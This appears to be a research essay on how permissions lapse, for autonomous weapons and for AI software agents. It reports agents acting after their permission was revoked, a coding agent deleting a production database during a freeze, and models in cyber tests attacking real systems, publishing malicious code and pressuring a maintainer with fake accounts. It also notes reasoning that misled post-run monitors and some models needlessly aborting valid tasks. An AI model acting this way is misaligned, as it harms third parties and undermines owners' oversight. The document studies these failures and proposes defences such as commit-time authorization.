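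| Time since last check | 0.1% a minute | 1% a minute | 10% a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 5 minutes | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 40 minutes | 3.9% | 33% | 98% |

The formula assumes that the last check was correct, that the rate stays constant and that nobody who gives up starts fighting again. None of these assumptions is quite true in war. Surrenders come in clusters, and the attacker's own first shot may incapacitate the target.

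It also assumes that people who surrender stay where they are. Sparrow points out that captors eventually take prisoners away, so the risk does not rise in proportion to time. At a rate of 1 percent a minute, if captors collected people on average 20 minutes after they surrendered, about 17 percent of those still present after 40 minutes would have surrendered, instead of 33 percent. The share would never exceed 20 percent, but it keeps rising where no troops are close enough to collect anyone.

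The formula can set the length of a lease. The earlier rule was to hold fire once the chance of surrender reaches s / (s + k), where s is the cost of sparing an active fighter and k the cost of attacking someone who has surrendered. A check becomes too old to rely on after

t = ln(1 + s/k) / r

If attacking a surrendered person is 20 times as bad as sparing a fighter, and the surrender rate is 1 percent a minute, the lease on permission to attack should last just under five minutes. If an enemy unit is collapsing and the rate is 10 percent a minute, the lease should last about 29 seconds.

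Some of the delay is unavoidable. Every action has a *commit point*, the last moment at which the agent can still withhold it. If nobody can divert a missile during its final 30 seconds, a 0.5 percent risk remains at the middle rate, however often the weapon checked before then.

### Tight and long leashes

Sparrow distinguishes between weapons on a *tight leash* and a *long leash*. A weapon on a tight leash travels fast or over a short distance and chooses among a few targets that its user is watching at launch, so the user can check for surrender before releasing it. A weapon on a long leash, such as an uncrewed submarine sent to attack every military ship in a wide area, may search for a long time or attack targets that nobody has singled out.

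Sparrow compares the tight leash to firing a torpedo that cannot be recalled. A heavyweight torpedo fired at maximum range may run for up to 40 minutes, during which the target ship could surrender. In his view, sinking it would then be a tragedy but not a war crime. The person who fired would bear no moral responsibility, provided the ship was a lawful target at launch and had given no sign of surrendering.

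Forty minutes is a long delay for a tight leash. If warships surrendered at 1 percent a minute, one target in three would have surrendered before the torpedo arrived. The example is persuasive because warships seldom surrender, so the surrender rate, r, is very small. The length of the leash should therefore depend on rt, the surrender rate multiplied by the delay, not just the delay. A ship that has stopped and is lowering its boats may surrender at any moment, so firing a slow torpedo at it is much harder to defend.

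A long leash also increases the number of possible targets. If each of n units surrenders independently at rate r, the chance that at least one has surrendered by time t is 1 − exp(−nrt). With 20 units and a rate of 1 percent a minute, that chance is 86 percent after ten minutes. The weapon may not find the unit that surrendered, but its user cannot assume that every unit in the area is still fighting.

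Sparrow reaches a similar conclusion by asking what it means to launch such a machine. If the machine is a weapon, launching it seems to amount to attacking every unit that fits its targeting criteria, including any that later surrenders. To avoid this, the user could treat the machine as a platform, like an aircraft, that makes its own attacks later, but then it is unclear who is responsible for those attacks.

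The ICRC rejects that solution. It treats each strike as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, because people have to make the legal assessment and can only do so before activation. This is the better view, since a machine cannot be held responsible for an attack. Sparrow is undecided about weapons that could strike long after launch. He thinks a low enough risk might make them acceptable, but still feels it would be wrong to launch one that could strike months later whether or not its target had surrendered.

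### Asking a person and limiting the targets

The most direct way to keep a permission up to date is to ask a person before every attack. If an operator looks at the target and approves a strike that lands seconds later, t is almost zero. But this requires a working link and enough time to decide. As Sparrow says, armies want autonomous weapons largely because they can operate without a link and react faster than people. A weapon that needs a person's approval for each attack is also not autonomous under the usual definition.

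An operator's approval should also expire, like any other lease, because the information it is based on goes out of date. If a drone takes six minutes to get into position after an operator approves a target, that information is six minutes old when the drone fires.

John Canning, an influential early participant in the American debate, proposed that autonomous weapons attack only other uncrewed machines, or an enemy's weapons instead of the people using them. He imagined robots that destroy rifles with diamond-tipped saws. Sparrow replies that a weapon that may attack only other robots would have little military use, and that a robotic tank may look just like one with a crew. A strike that disables an artillery piece can kill the gunners, and one aimed at a ship's gun can hole the ship. Non-lethal weapons are not a complete answer either, because a rubber bullet can kill someone it hits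 in the temple, and people who have surrendered have a right not to be attacked even with non-lethal weapons.

Sparrow is more hopeful about limiting autonomous weapons to kinds of warfare in which surrender is rare or easy to recognise. The American CAPTOR mine, for example, carried a torpedo for use only against submerged enemy submarines. It was unlikely to attack a crew that had surrendered, because submarines normally surface to surrender.

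He also includes air combat, because aircraft have no widely agreed way to surrender. Including it spares the designer from building a surrender detector, but doesn't help aircrew who want to give up. If states ever agreed on a signal, weapons built without a detector would need new sensors or software.

Limits on time and area reduce the delay and the number of possible targets. They are easy to build and test, since a weapon needs only a clock and a way to determine its position. But they don't protect a soldier who surrenders inside the permitted area before the time limit expires.

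### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed a more demanding check, which they called an *ethical governor*. It is software that sits between the part of a robot that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out. A proposal to use lethal force has to pass four tests:

1. The robot must have identified the target with enough certainty for the mission.
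2. No prohibition in the law of war or the rules of engagement may apply.
3. At least one rule must positively require lethal force in this situation.
4. Some combination of weapon and firing position must keep the expected collateral damage acceptably low.

If any test fails, the robot does not fire. The governor gathers evidence again each time the robot proposes an action, instead of relying on an old assessment. If it blocks an attack because the target has surrendered or is wounded, it reclassifies him as a non-combatant and signals friendly forces to take him prisoner.

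The third test defaults to restraint, because the robot holds fire if the rules of engagement do not cover the situation. But the second test treats surrender as a prohibition, so the governor blocks an attack on that ground only if the robot's sensors have reported a surrender. If they miss a man's raised hands and the other tests succeed, the robot may fire at him. Saltzer and Schroeder warned against this kind of design, in which an error leads to access instead of refusal.

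A stricter governor would require recent evidence that the target is still fighting. Like a weapon limited to enemies who are clearly not incapacitated, it would spare soldiers lying in ambush, but it would also spare someone whose surrender it had missed.

Arkin and his colleagues acknowledged assuming that robots would eventually be able to identify targets accurately and measure their own uncertainty. They tested the governor in a simulator, which can show whether its logic works but not whether a robot would recognise surrender.

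Musandu (2014) objected that the governor could become a "functionality choke" that blocked many lawful attacks, but his own design also holds back in some cases. The weapon creates a new timestamped record each time it senses a target, even one it has seen before. If a record triggers more than one rule, the weapon waits for another record. One rule makes it keep following someone who has complied with a demand to surrender, without attacking him.

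### The American directive

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is a revision, and was still the most recent version in March 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive requires testing to ensure that weapons complete engagements within the timeframe and geographic area that the commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from its operator before continuing.

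This clause works like a lease that limits area as well as time. A weapon that runs out of time cannot continue merely because nobody has told it to stop. But the clause does not set a maximum time, so a commander who intends a long search can authorise one. It also does not require the weapon to stop when a target surrenders. The directive separately requires users to follow the law of war, but a weapon could satisfy this clause and still strike a man who had already surrendered.

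The clause may have changed since then. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and yearly reviews after that. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego quotes the memorandum's aim to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks of a revision that shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment over the use of force.

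The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions instead of wholesale change. The clause on ending an engagement matters more than the definitions to someone trying to surrender. If a new version dropped that clause, a weapon that had run past its intended time or area could keep attacking on outdated information.

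### A treaty or case-by-case judgment

The ICRC wants binding limits that no commander could extend. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The rest could operate only in places without civilians, and a treaty would limit how long they operate, over what area and how many times they may strike. A person would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off in time. Where that is not feasible, the weapon would need a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it.

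In the ICRC's view, such a mechanism does not by itself meet the legal duty to take precautions. If an army could feasibly use another weapon that lets an operator step in and prevent civilian harm, the law may require it to choose that weapon. A commander who had a slower option could not then argue that the attack was too fast for anyone to stop.

Wood defends case-by-case judgment in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*. He imagines an enemy headquarters in a city, with soldiers and five to ten civilians inside. A precision-guided bomb would kill everyone inside. An armed autonomous drone that recognises uniforms would kill the soldiers and, by mistake, three to five civilians. Wood argues that if the attack is otherwise lawful, the commander must use the drone. The ICRC's proposed treaty would forbid the drone because it targets people.

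The possibility of surrender strengthens Wood's example, because a drone that enters the building might detect raised hands, whereas nobody can surrender to a falling bomb. However, no public test shows how reliably any machine can recognise raised hands. Wood also gives the commander unusually good information, including the number of civilians the drone is likely to kill.

Wood is right that a short attack on one building, where the alternative is a bomb, should not fall under the same rule as a drone that hunts people across a district for hours. The ICRC has the better case on the second kind of use, because a commander cannot sensibly weigh the risk to people who surrender if nobody has measured how often the weapon fails to recognize them. Wood also accepts that a weapon without limits on time and area could present grave risks.

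The UN talks had produced principles but no treaty by the end of 2025. In 2019, the parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons reaffirmed that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. That year, their group of experts agreed that human judgment is essential to ensuring that these weapons are used lawfully. The General Assembly passed resolutions on the subject in 2023 and 2024. The UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC have called on states to finish negotiating binding rules by 2026.

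Even without a treaty, states can build weapons that hold fire unless permission is confirmed. According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons other than mines already have an operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene. The worry is that armies will relax this supervision as they use such weapons against more kinds of target.

### Jamming, feigning and lost missions

An enemy who knows that a weapon stops when it loses contact has a reason to jam its link. The 2012 US directive, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure.

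A lease makes jamming less effective because the weapon can continue until the lease expires. If five minutes remain, one minute of jamming won't stop it. A shorter lease better protects people who surrender but makes the weapon easier to jam. Jamming also does less damage to the mission if a drone whose lease has expired withdraws and tries to restore contact, because it can then return, than if it lands in enemy territory.

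A weapon that keeps attacking after losing its link is also a risk to its owner, because it cannot receive news of a ceasefire or a warning that it is attacking its own side.

Some weapons need less restraint. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles may have only seconds to act, and everyone on board could die if it holds fire. A missile has no crew, so r is zero and the permission to destroy it does not lapse through surrender. The gun can safely keep firing under jamming as long as it can distinguish missiles from crewed aircraft.

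Feigned surrender is harder to deal with, because even a half-convincing gesture may create enough doubt to stop an attack. Pretending is less useful if the weapon stays to watch, as with drones that cannot take prisoners, because a person who picks up his rifle again and aims it gives new evidence that he is fighting.

An army that holds back will sometimes fail a mission as a result. The lease formula accounts for this through s. If the importance of a mission made sparing an active fighter twice as bad, so that attacking a surrendered person was only ten times as bad as sparing an active fighter, the lease in the earlier example would grow from about five minutes to nine and a half. The longer lease would let an attacker rely on older information about a target he cannot currently see, but it would not let him ignore a surrender that he sees or should see.

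### When stopping does damage

Holding back before an action begins usually leaves things as they were, but stopping halfway may not. A missile diverted in flight still has to come down somewhere, so the operator needs to choose an empty place before launch. A car that stops in a motorway lane because its driver does not respond can cause a crash.

Safety mechanisms can also hurt people. One of Musandu's rules destroys a weapon that can no longer move. The explosion could kill a soldier who had just surrendered to it, or a medic treating him. Another rule disarms the weapon if it breaks down or if people who are not hostile capture it. Disarming is safer for anyone nearby, although it may leave explosives for somebody to clear.

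Software agents can do the same kind of damage. An agent might withdraw money from one account and stop before depositing it in another, or delete old files before it has finished copying them. In each case, the owner would be better off if the agent had finished or never started.

Databases avoid this by grouping related changes into a *transaction*, which takes effect completely or not at all. If something fails halfway, the database undoes the changes it has already made. An agent that moves money between two accounts in the same bank can often work this way, so it can stop safely at any time before the transaction takes effect.

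Many actions cannot always be undone. An agent cannot unsend an email, and a bank may be unable to recover money it has sent to another bank. For these actions, designers should make the agent check its permission before the first step that would do harm if the remaining steps never happened. They also need to decide in advance how the agent should finish or make things safe if its permission ends after that step.

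## Whether software agents notice that a permission has lapsed

A software agent can stop in time, or make a half-finished task safe, only if it finds out that its permission has ended. This takes three abilities:

- looking for evidence that the permission has ended;
- understanding that evidence; and
- stopping because of it.

Soldiers can have one of these abilities without the next. The soldier who fired first at Shejaiya reportedly saw the white flag but misread it, while the Apache crew near Baghdad understood that the two men were surrendering but did not stop attacking.

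Researchers can test these abilities separately in software. They can end a permission at a chosen moment, control the information the agent receives about it, and rerun the same task with that information changed.

### Changing a permission in the middle of a task

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested five language models as agents on 18 tasks, each ending in a lasting change to a service. The agent read the relevant information, prepared the change and then made it. Its instructions allowed the change only while the owner's approval and the conditions under which the owner gave it still held.

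Partway through, usually just after the agent had prepared the change, the permission ended. In some runs the owner withdrew the approval. In others a fact on which the approval depended changed, such as the version of a record, which is a lapse condition. The agent then worked under one of three conditions:

- It received no signal.
- It received a notice of the change, together with the result of its preparation.
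- It received no notice, but had a status tool that it could use at any time to check.

Each task had two different changes, so each model had 36 runs per condition. The table shows the number of *unauthorised completions*, in which the agent finished the task by making a change it no longer had permission to make. The counts come from the services' records, so they do not depend on the model's report of its actions.

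| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which it used the tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

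Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused many of the runs under a cybersecurity filter that also catches harmless work.

The results without a signal overstate how careless the agents were. In 22 of the 36 runs, nothing the agent could read would have revealed the change, so any agent that finished the task did so without permission. A soldier in that position would not be at fault under Article 41. The other 14 runs are closer to a surrender that an attacker should have recognised, because the agent's ordinary tools would have shown the change if it had looked again. GPT-5.6 Sol still completed 8 of these without permission, Sonnet 9, Qwen 11 and Gemma 13. Fable completed 6 of the 11 that its provider allowed.

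A notice greatly reduced unauthorised completions, particularly for GPT and the two Claude models. Qwen improved least, but in 12 of its 15 unauthorised completions it had sent the final change in the same message as the preparation, so it had passed the commit point before the notice could arrive. A developer could prevent this by making the agent wait for the result of its preparation before sending the change.

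Santos-Grueiro also compared pairs of runs in which the agent had behaved identically until the permission changed. A notice reduced unauthorised completions from 29 to 0 in Sonnet's 34 pairs and from 17 to 0 in GPT's 20 pairs. The other three models also improved. Differences earlier in the task are therefore unlikely to explain the result.

Some changes left a legitimate way to finish, such as getting up-to-date information and trying again. Instead of always giving up after a notice, GPT went on to finish 11 of the 36 tasks with valid permission, and Sonnet finished 8.

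### Why a status tool is not enough

A status tool gives the agent access to the same kind of information as a notice, but the agent has to ask for it. Suppose an agent looks with probability *l*, understands what it finds with probability *u*, and then stops with probability *s*. The chance that the evidence stops it is

l × u × s

A notice brings *l* close to 1, because the message arrives whether or not the agent asks. With a status tool, *l* depends on how often the agent uses it. Sonnet used the tool after the change in 12 of 36 runs, so *l* was about one third. Even if Sonnet had understood and obeyed every answer, the tool could have stopped it in only about a third of runs.

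The totals fit this explanation closely. GPT left the tool unused after the change in 2 runs and made an unauthorised change in 2. Sonnet left it unused in 24 runs and made an unauthorised change in 24, though it did not complete the task in two of those. The totals do not prove that these were the same runs. Sonnet had no unauthorised completions when it received a notice, which suggests that its main weakness was failing to check.

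The other models sometimes made unauthorised changes even in runs where they used the tool. Gemma left the tool unused in 30 runs but made an unauthorised change in 33, so it did both in at least 3 runs. By the same reasoning, Fable did both in at least 4. They may have checked only after making the change, or gone ahead despite the result.

A model that reliably checks its permission in one setting may not in another. In a second experiment, Santos-Grueiro had agents fix bugs in a software library and publish the result. The release instructions named a command for checking the approval. After the agents saw a valid approval, the owner silently withdrew it. In 12 such runs, GPT, Fable and Sonnet never checked again before first trying to publish, even though GPT had checked in almost every run of the service study. When the withdrawal was visible, the same three models published to a separately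 approved test site in all 12 runs.

A permission can also end after even a diligent agent's last check, so Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service verify the permission at the commit point.

Developers may not notice these failures if they measure only whether an agent finishes its task. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable permission to three customer-service tasks from *τ-bench*, a widely used test of software agents. When the permission ended just before the first change, GPT, Gemma, Fable and Sonnet made the change anyway in every run. The models had no warning, so the result shows little about their judgment. But the official scorer gave them full marks because it checks only the final state of the database.

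### Stopping when nothing has changed

An agent that refused every task would never act without permission, so a fair test also has to count false alarms. In another experiment, Santos-Grueiro showed each model the result of a validity check and asked it to go ahead or abort. Each of the 54 tasks ran once with everything in order and four times with something wrong. The check flagged a problem in 215 of the 216 altered runs.

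Qwen went ahead in 207 of the 215 flagged runs, GPT in 4, and Gemma and Sonnet in none. Qwen did not have to look for the evidence in these runs, so it must have failed either to understand the evidence or to act on it.

Those three models also aborted many of the 54 valid tasks. Gemma aborted 29, Sonnet 32 and GPT all 54. GPT's stated reason was that it needed to check again, which the experiment did not allow. In the service study, where the agents could read information again before acting, both GPT and Sonnet completed all 72 runs in which nothing changed. Their needless aborts therefore seem to depend on the setting. Letting an agent check information again before acting may prevent such aborts as well as unauthorised actions.

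These experiments are better evidence for differences between conditions than for general failure rates. The 18 service tasks were synthetic, and each model attempted each combination of task, change and condition only once. Zero unauthorised completions in 36 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10 percent. The prompt also stated the authorisation rule explicitly. Agents may do worse when an owner says only "update the customer's account" without specifying which facts should make them stop.

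### A database deleted during a freeze

In 2025, an AI coding agent from Replit deleted a live production database during a "code and action freeze". According to Digitalis, the freeze was an explicit instruction to make no further changes without permission.

The freeze withdrew the agent's permission by notice, so the agent did not have to infer from other evidence that its permission had ended. It may have misunderstood the instruction or failed to follow it, and Digitalis allows for either explanation. A single incident cannot show how often agents ignore a freeze, but it does show that telling an agent to stop may not protect a database that the agent can still delete.

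### When the premise of a permission is false

In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in cybersecurity tests of its Claude models. In each test, a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computers. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The models broke into real systems.

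The models only ever had permission to attack computers that belonged to the exercise, so their permission did not lapse at a particular moment, as a soldier's permission to attack an enemy does when that enemy surrenders. But like the soldier, they had to recognise from the evidence that they had no permission for what they were about to do. The prompts made this harder by not specifying which systems were part of the exercise.

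In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's live database. Throughout the incident, its written reasoning usually described the internet as simulated.

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognized that the systems in the incident were real. It showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and they judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning had clearly treated only about 1 percent that way. The model could understand the evidence but did not do so while pursuing the task. The Israeli troops at Shejaiya similarly explained away real appeals for help.

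Anthropic also replayed parts of the incidents with different information to see what would make the models stop. The models included Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, and an unreleased research model, which had attacked outside systems after its assigned target shut down.

| Model | What Anthropic added | Result in the replays |
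|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Technical hints that the systems were real | No significant change in its actions |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was live on the public internet | It never published the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the task's limits, as the latest message | It stopped in 90% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% |
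| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | It acted on the company's site in 67%, compared with 69% without the record |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site that access was not permitted | It acted in 23%, nearly always only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator forbidding access | It took no further action on the site |
| Research model | A way to end the impossible task without penalty | It quit within four turns every time after its target shut down |

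Adding technical hints just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent. But it went beyond the exercise in about 45 percent of replays with or without the hints.

The reminders worked much better, but their effect faded as the model continued with its task. A designer could assume that each reminder works only briefly and repeat it before every action that could do serious harm.

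Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. In replays, its reasoning included questions about the site's ownership or its own permission only 1.5 percent of the time. When Anthropic asked who had granted the permission, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

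The research model stopped on its own after recognising the name of a real company. That was partly luck, because it backed off in only 5.5 percent of replays from the same point. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task when it could no longer reach its target, but a fault in the test software blocked the command. The model tried to stop seven more times during the run, and it also broke into an outside system.

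Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or greater severity. This suggests that such incidents are rare but does not establish an error rate, since most of those runs may have offered no opportunity for the same mistake. The conditions were also unusual. The models were instructed to attack, ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, and worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours at a time. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

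The replays also have limits. Many began after the model had already started to misbehave, which may have made it more likely to continue. Other AI models judged the results, and Anthropic was investigating its own product. It has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to investigate separately.

### Telling an agent that its target is a real person

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026. The model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of AISI's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Internet access was on by design, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the conditions as "deliberately permissive".

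In the most severe case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI (2026). The model wrote in its reasoning that GitHub, which hosted the project, was probably "genuinely real". But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model appears to have decided the developers were part of the test.

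AISI then replayed the scenario in a simulation. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, but the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

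In those situations the model could state the relevant fact but did not act on it, whereas notices had worked well in Santos-Grueiro's experiments. One possible reason is that Santos-Grueiro's prompt had already told the agents what should happen if approval was lost, so the notice only had to supply the missing fact. An agent told only that someone is real still has to work out that it must not proceed.

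The replays of Opus 4.7 fit this explanation, since evidence that the company was real had no effect but a notice forbidding access did. Mythos 5 fits less well, because it abandoned its original route after a plain statement that a system was live, with no mention of permission. Until someone tests the difference directly, the safest notice states both what has changed and what the agent may no longer do.

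AISI's replays were simulations, so the model was right if it concluded that the people in them were not real. Järviniemi and colleagues still treat the attacks as important evidence because the model's justifications for that conclusion were invalid. An agent that reasons the same way outside a test could conclude that real people are not real.

Newer Claude models do better in tests of this kind. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or because they recognise they are being tested. If recognition explains much of the difference,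 the improvement may not carry over to real work.

A new model can be less restrained than its predecessors. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without authorization more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

An agent's mistaken reasoning can also mislead its supervisors. Anthropic found that monitors that review a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the model's account that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action while the agent is still working, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

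## Enforcing withdrawal at the moment a software agent acts

An agent can read and obey every notice and still act without permission, because the permission may end after its last check. Suppose a coding agent is about to release a new version of a website. It checks the owner's approval and finds it valid, but the owner revokes it a moment later. The agent submits the release, and the hosting service confirms that the files, destination and settings match what the agent prepared. The new version goes live and the task counts as a success, even though the owner had already revoked approval.

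Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* fault. Checking the release more carefully would not have helped, because only the approval had changed and the hosting service never checked the approval.

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about approval faults that the makers of three agent products had since fixed. In five of them, an approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it. For example, a product called OpenClaw could run a script that the user had approved even after someone had rewritten it. In the other 12, the approval had never covered what the product did. For example, one approval screen left out part of the command. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection doesn't show how common such faults are in other products.

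### One complete justification

Under *commit-time authorization*, the service that makes a change decides at the commit point whether to allow it. It needs at least one complete and current justification for the exact change it is about to make. A justification has up to five parts:

| Part | What the service checks | Website example |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Someone entitled to approve this exact action has done so and has not withdrawn approval | The owner's approval is still valid |
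| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | Nobody has changed the live site since the owner reviewed it |
| Dependencies | Everything that had to happen first has happened | The security review is complete |
| Binding | The request matches what the owner approved | The files and destination are the same |
| Eligible path | The route that produced the request is still open | Nobody has cancelled this branch of the work |

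Every action needs a grant and a binding, and the owner's policy determines which other parts are required. The service refuses the action if any required part is missing or out of date. This check covers both ways a permission can end, because withdrawal by notice removes the grant and a lapse condition usually makes a premise false.

The parts must also belong together. Suppose an agent wants to change the status of a customer-support ticket:

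1. A manager gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7.
2. Someone edits the ticket, which becomes version 8.
3. The manager gives approval 4 for version 8 and later revokes it.
4. Nobody revokes approval 3.

A service that checks each part separately will find a valid grant from approval 3 and a correct statement, issued with approval 4, that the ticket is at version 8. Together they look like permission to change version 8, but the manager gave approval 3 for an older version and has withdrawn approval 4, so nobody has given that permission.

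To prevent this, each statement carries its justification's identifier, and the service does not combine statements from different justifications. Approval 3 then fails because its version is out of date, and approval 4 fails because the manager revoked it. If the manager had also given a valid approval 5 for version 8, the change could go ahead. Santos-Grueiro constructed this example for testing, and none of the 17 advisories describes a real case of it.

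The check and the change also have to happen as a single step. The service can lock the ticket, check the justification, make the change and release the lock. A revocation blocks the change only if it arrives before this step.

This is harder when one service holds the approvals and another holds the tickets, because neither can lock the other's records. In that case, the approval service issues a *reservation*, a short-lived, single-use permission for the exact change. The ticket service uses up the reservation as it makes the change. Like any lease, a reservation can remain valid after the approval is revoked, so if an owner revokes approval one second into a ten-second reservation, the change may still go through.

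### What the protected services prevented

In one set of tests, three services each received four legitimate requests and four unauthorised ones. Without protection, all 12 unauthorised changes went through. Services that rechecked the record shortly before making a change stopped only three of them, and missed every case in which the permission ended after that check. Services that checked the full justification in the same step as the change refused all 12 and still made the 12 legitimate changes.

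Santos-Grueiro also added the check to LangChain, a toolkit for building agents. LangChain can pause for a person's approval, but it then carries out the action without checking whether anything has changed in the meantime. In 23 runs where circumstances had changed, it made 28 unauthorised changes to tickets. In matching runs, the added check refused all 28. No model could have prevented them, because the model had no turn between the change in circumstances and the action.

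An agent's own action can also end its permission. All five models in the study sent two ticket changes in one message, both approved for version 7 of the ticket. The first change created version 8, so the second no longer had a valid approval. Without the check, LangChain made the second change in all five cases. With the check, it blocked it.

The protected services made no unauthorised changes, which is unsurprising because the scoring applied the same rule as the services. The more informative result is that legitimate work continued. When nothing had changed, the protected services in the main study refused none of the agents' requests. In the software-release experiment, three of the models tried to publish after a silent revocation, in a total of 12 runs. The service refused, and in 11 of those runs the model then published to a test site for which it had separate approval.

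Some refusals were stricter than an owner would probably want. In the LangChain tests, the policy tied each approval to the version of the whole ticket, so editing a field the agent had never read made the approval out of date. This caused 16 refusals across the five models. A narrower policy would avoid them, but its author would have to know which fields mattered.

The checks add little delay. With separate approval and ticket services, a complete change typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds. Santos-Grueiro's software for selecting a justification added less than 1 millisecond on average compared with a simpler program given the same evidence. The initial check accounted for 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds of that. Competition for the same record had a larger effect. When 16 processes tried to change one ticket at once, at most one succeeded, because its change made the other 15 approvals outdated.

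In *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, Shu (2026) tested a similar design on 10,302 actions that agents had proposed in a security benchmark. A separate program changed the circumstances after approval so that 4,403 of the actions should no longer have gone ahead.

| What the system checked | Invalid actions that went ahead |
|---|---|
| Everything, but only in advance | 100% |
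| At the commit point, only that the action was unchanged | 61% |
| At the commit point, only that the permission was unchanged | 39% |
| At the commit point, both together | 0% |

The combined check also allowed all 5,899 actions that were still valid. A trained model that Shu tried as a gatekeeper refused everything, which supports using fixed rules for this step.

Santos-Grueiro used the proof-checking language Lean to prove that, in a mathematical model of the design, every change has a complete and valid justification when it takes effect. The proof assumes that every protected change goes through the service, and that the service checks and makes each change in a single step. To show that the grant and the version also belong together, the proof assumes that the services issuing statements are honest and never reuse an identifier. It does not cover bugs in the software that implements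 the model, or recovery after a crash. The policy must also list every fact that matters, because otherwise the service can follow the policy and still make a forbidden change.

### When cancelling does not stop the work

An agent that has run for weeks may have delegated work to other agents, queued jobs and scheduled tasks for next month. If its owner tells it to stop, the command may reach only the work that is running now. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that in widely used agent frameworks, work can still take effect after a user cancels it or it times out.

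Cancellation is often only a request to stop. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools. According to its developer documentation, cancelling a request does not forcibly end the tool's code, so a long-running tool has to check for the cancellation and stop itself.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how work can continue even when every local sign suggests it has stopped. Suppose a client's agent reserves some equipment and queues a message telling a remote worker program to confirm the order. The client then cancels. The system acknowledges the cancellation and revokes the agent's credential, and the agent's process ends. But the queue has already accepted the message, so the worker picks it up and confirms the order.

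Shutting down the worker could do other damage, because it may also be working for a second client. Zhu and Wang would let the worker continue a job only if another client's permission covers that job and the worker explicitly switches to that permission.

Their method aims to establish *root-scoped quiescence*. The *root* is the original permission from which the delegated ones derive, and quiescence means that nothing can still cause a new effect under it. The method works as follows:

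1. A central ledger retires the root permission, so nobody can issue new permissions under it. It also fixes the list of services and messages to account for.
2. Each service that can cause an effect puts up a *fence*, after which it refuses any action that relies on the retired permission.
3. Each service reports what happened to its outstanding work, including anything it accepted before the fence went up.
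4. A coordinator matches every message sent between services with a record that the recipient accepted it, refused it or let it expire.

The matching catches jobs in transit between services. A job can still be live even if the sending service correctly reported an empty outgoing queue just before sending it and the receiving service correctly reported an empty incoming queue just before receiving it.

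The result is one of three answers:

- **Stopped:** every service has put up its fence, and the records account for all the work.
- **Not stopped:** there is evidence of a job, message or permission that is still live.
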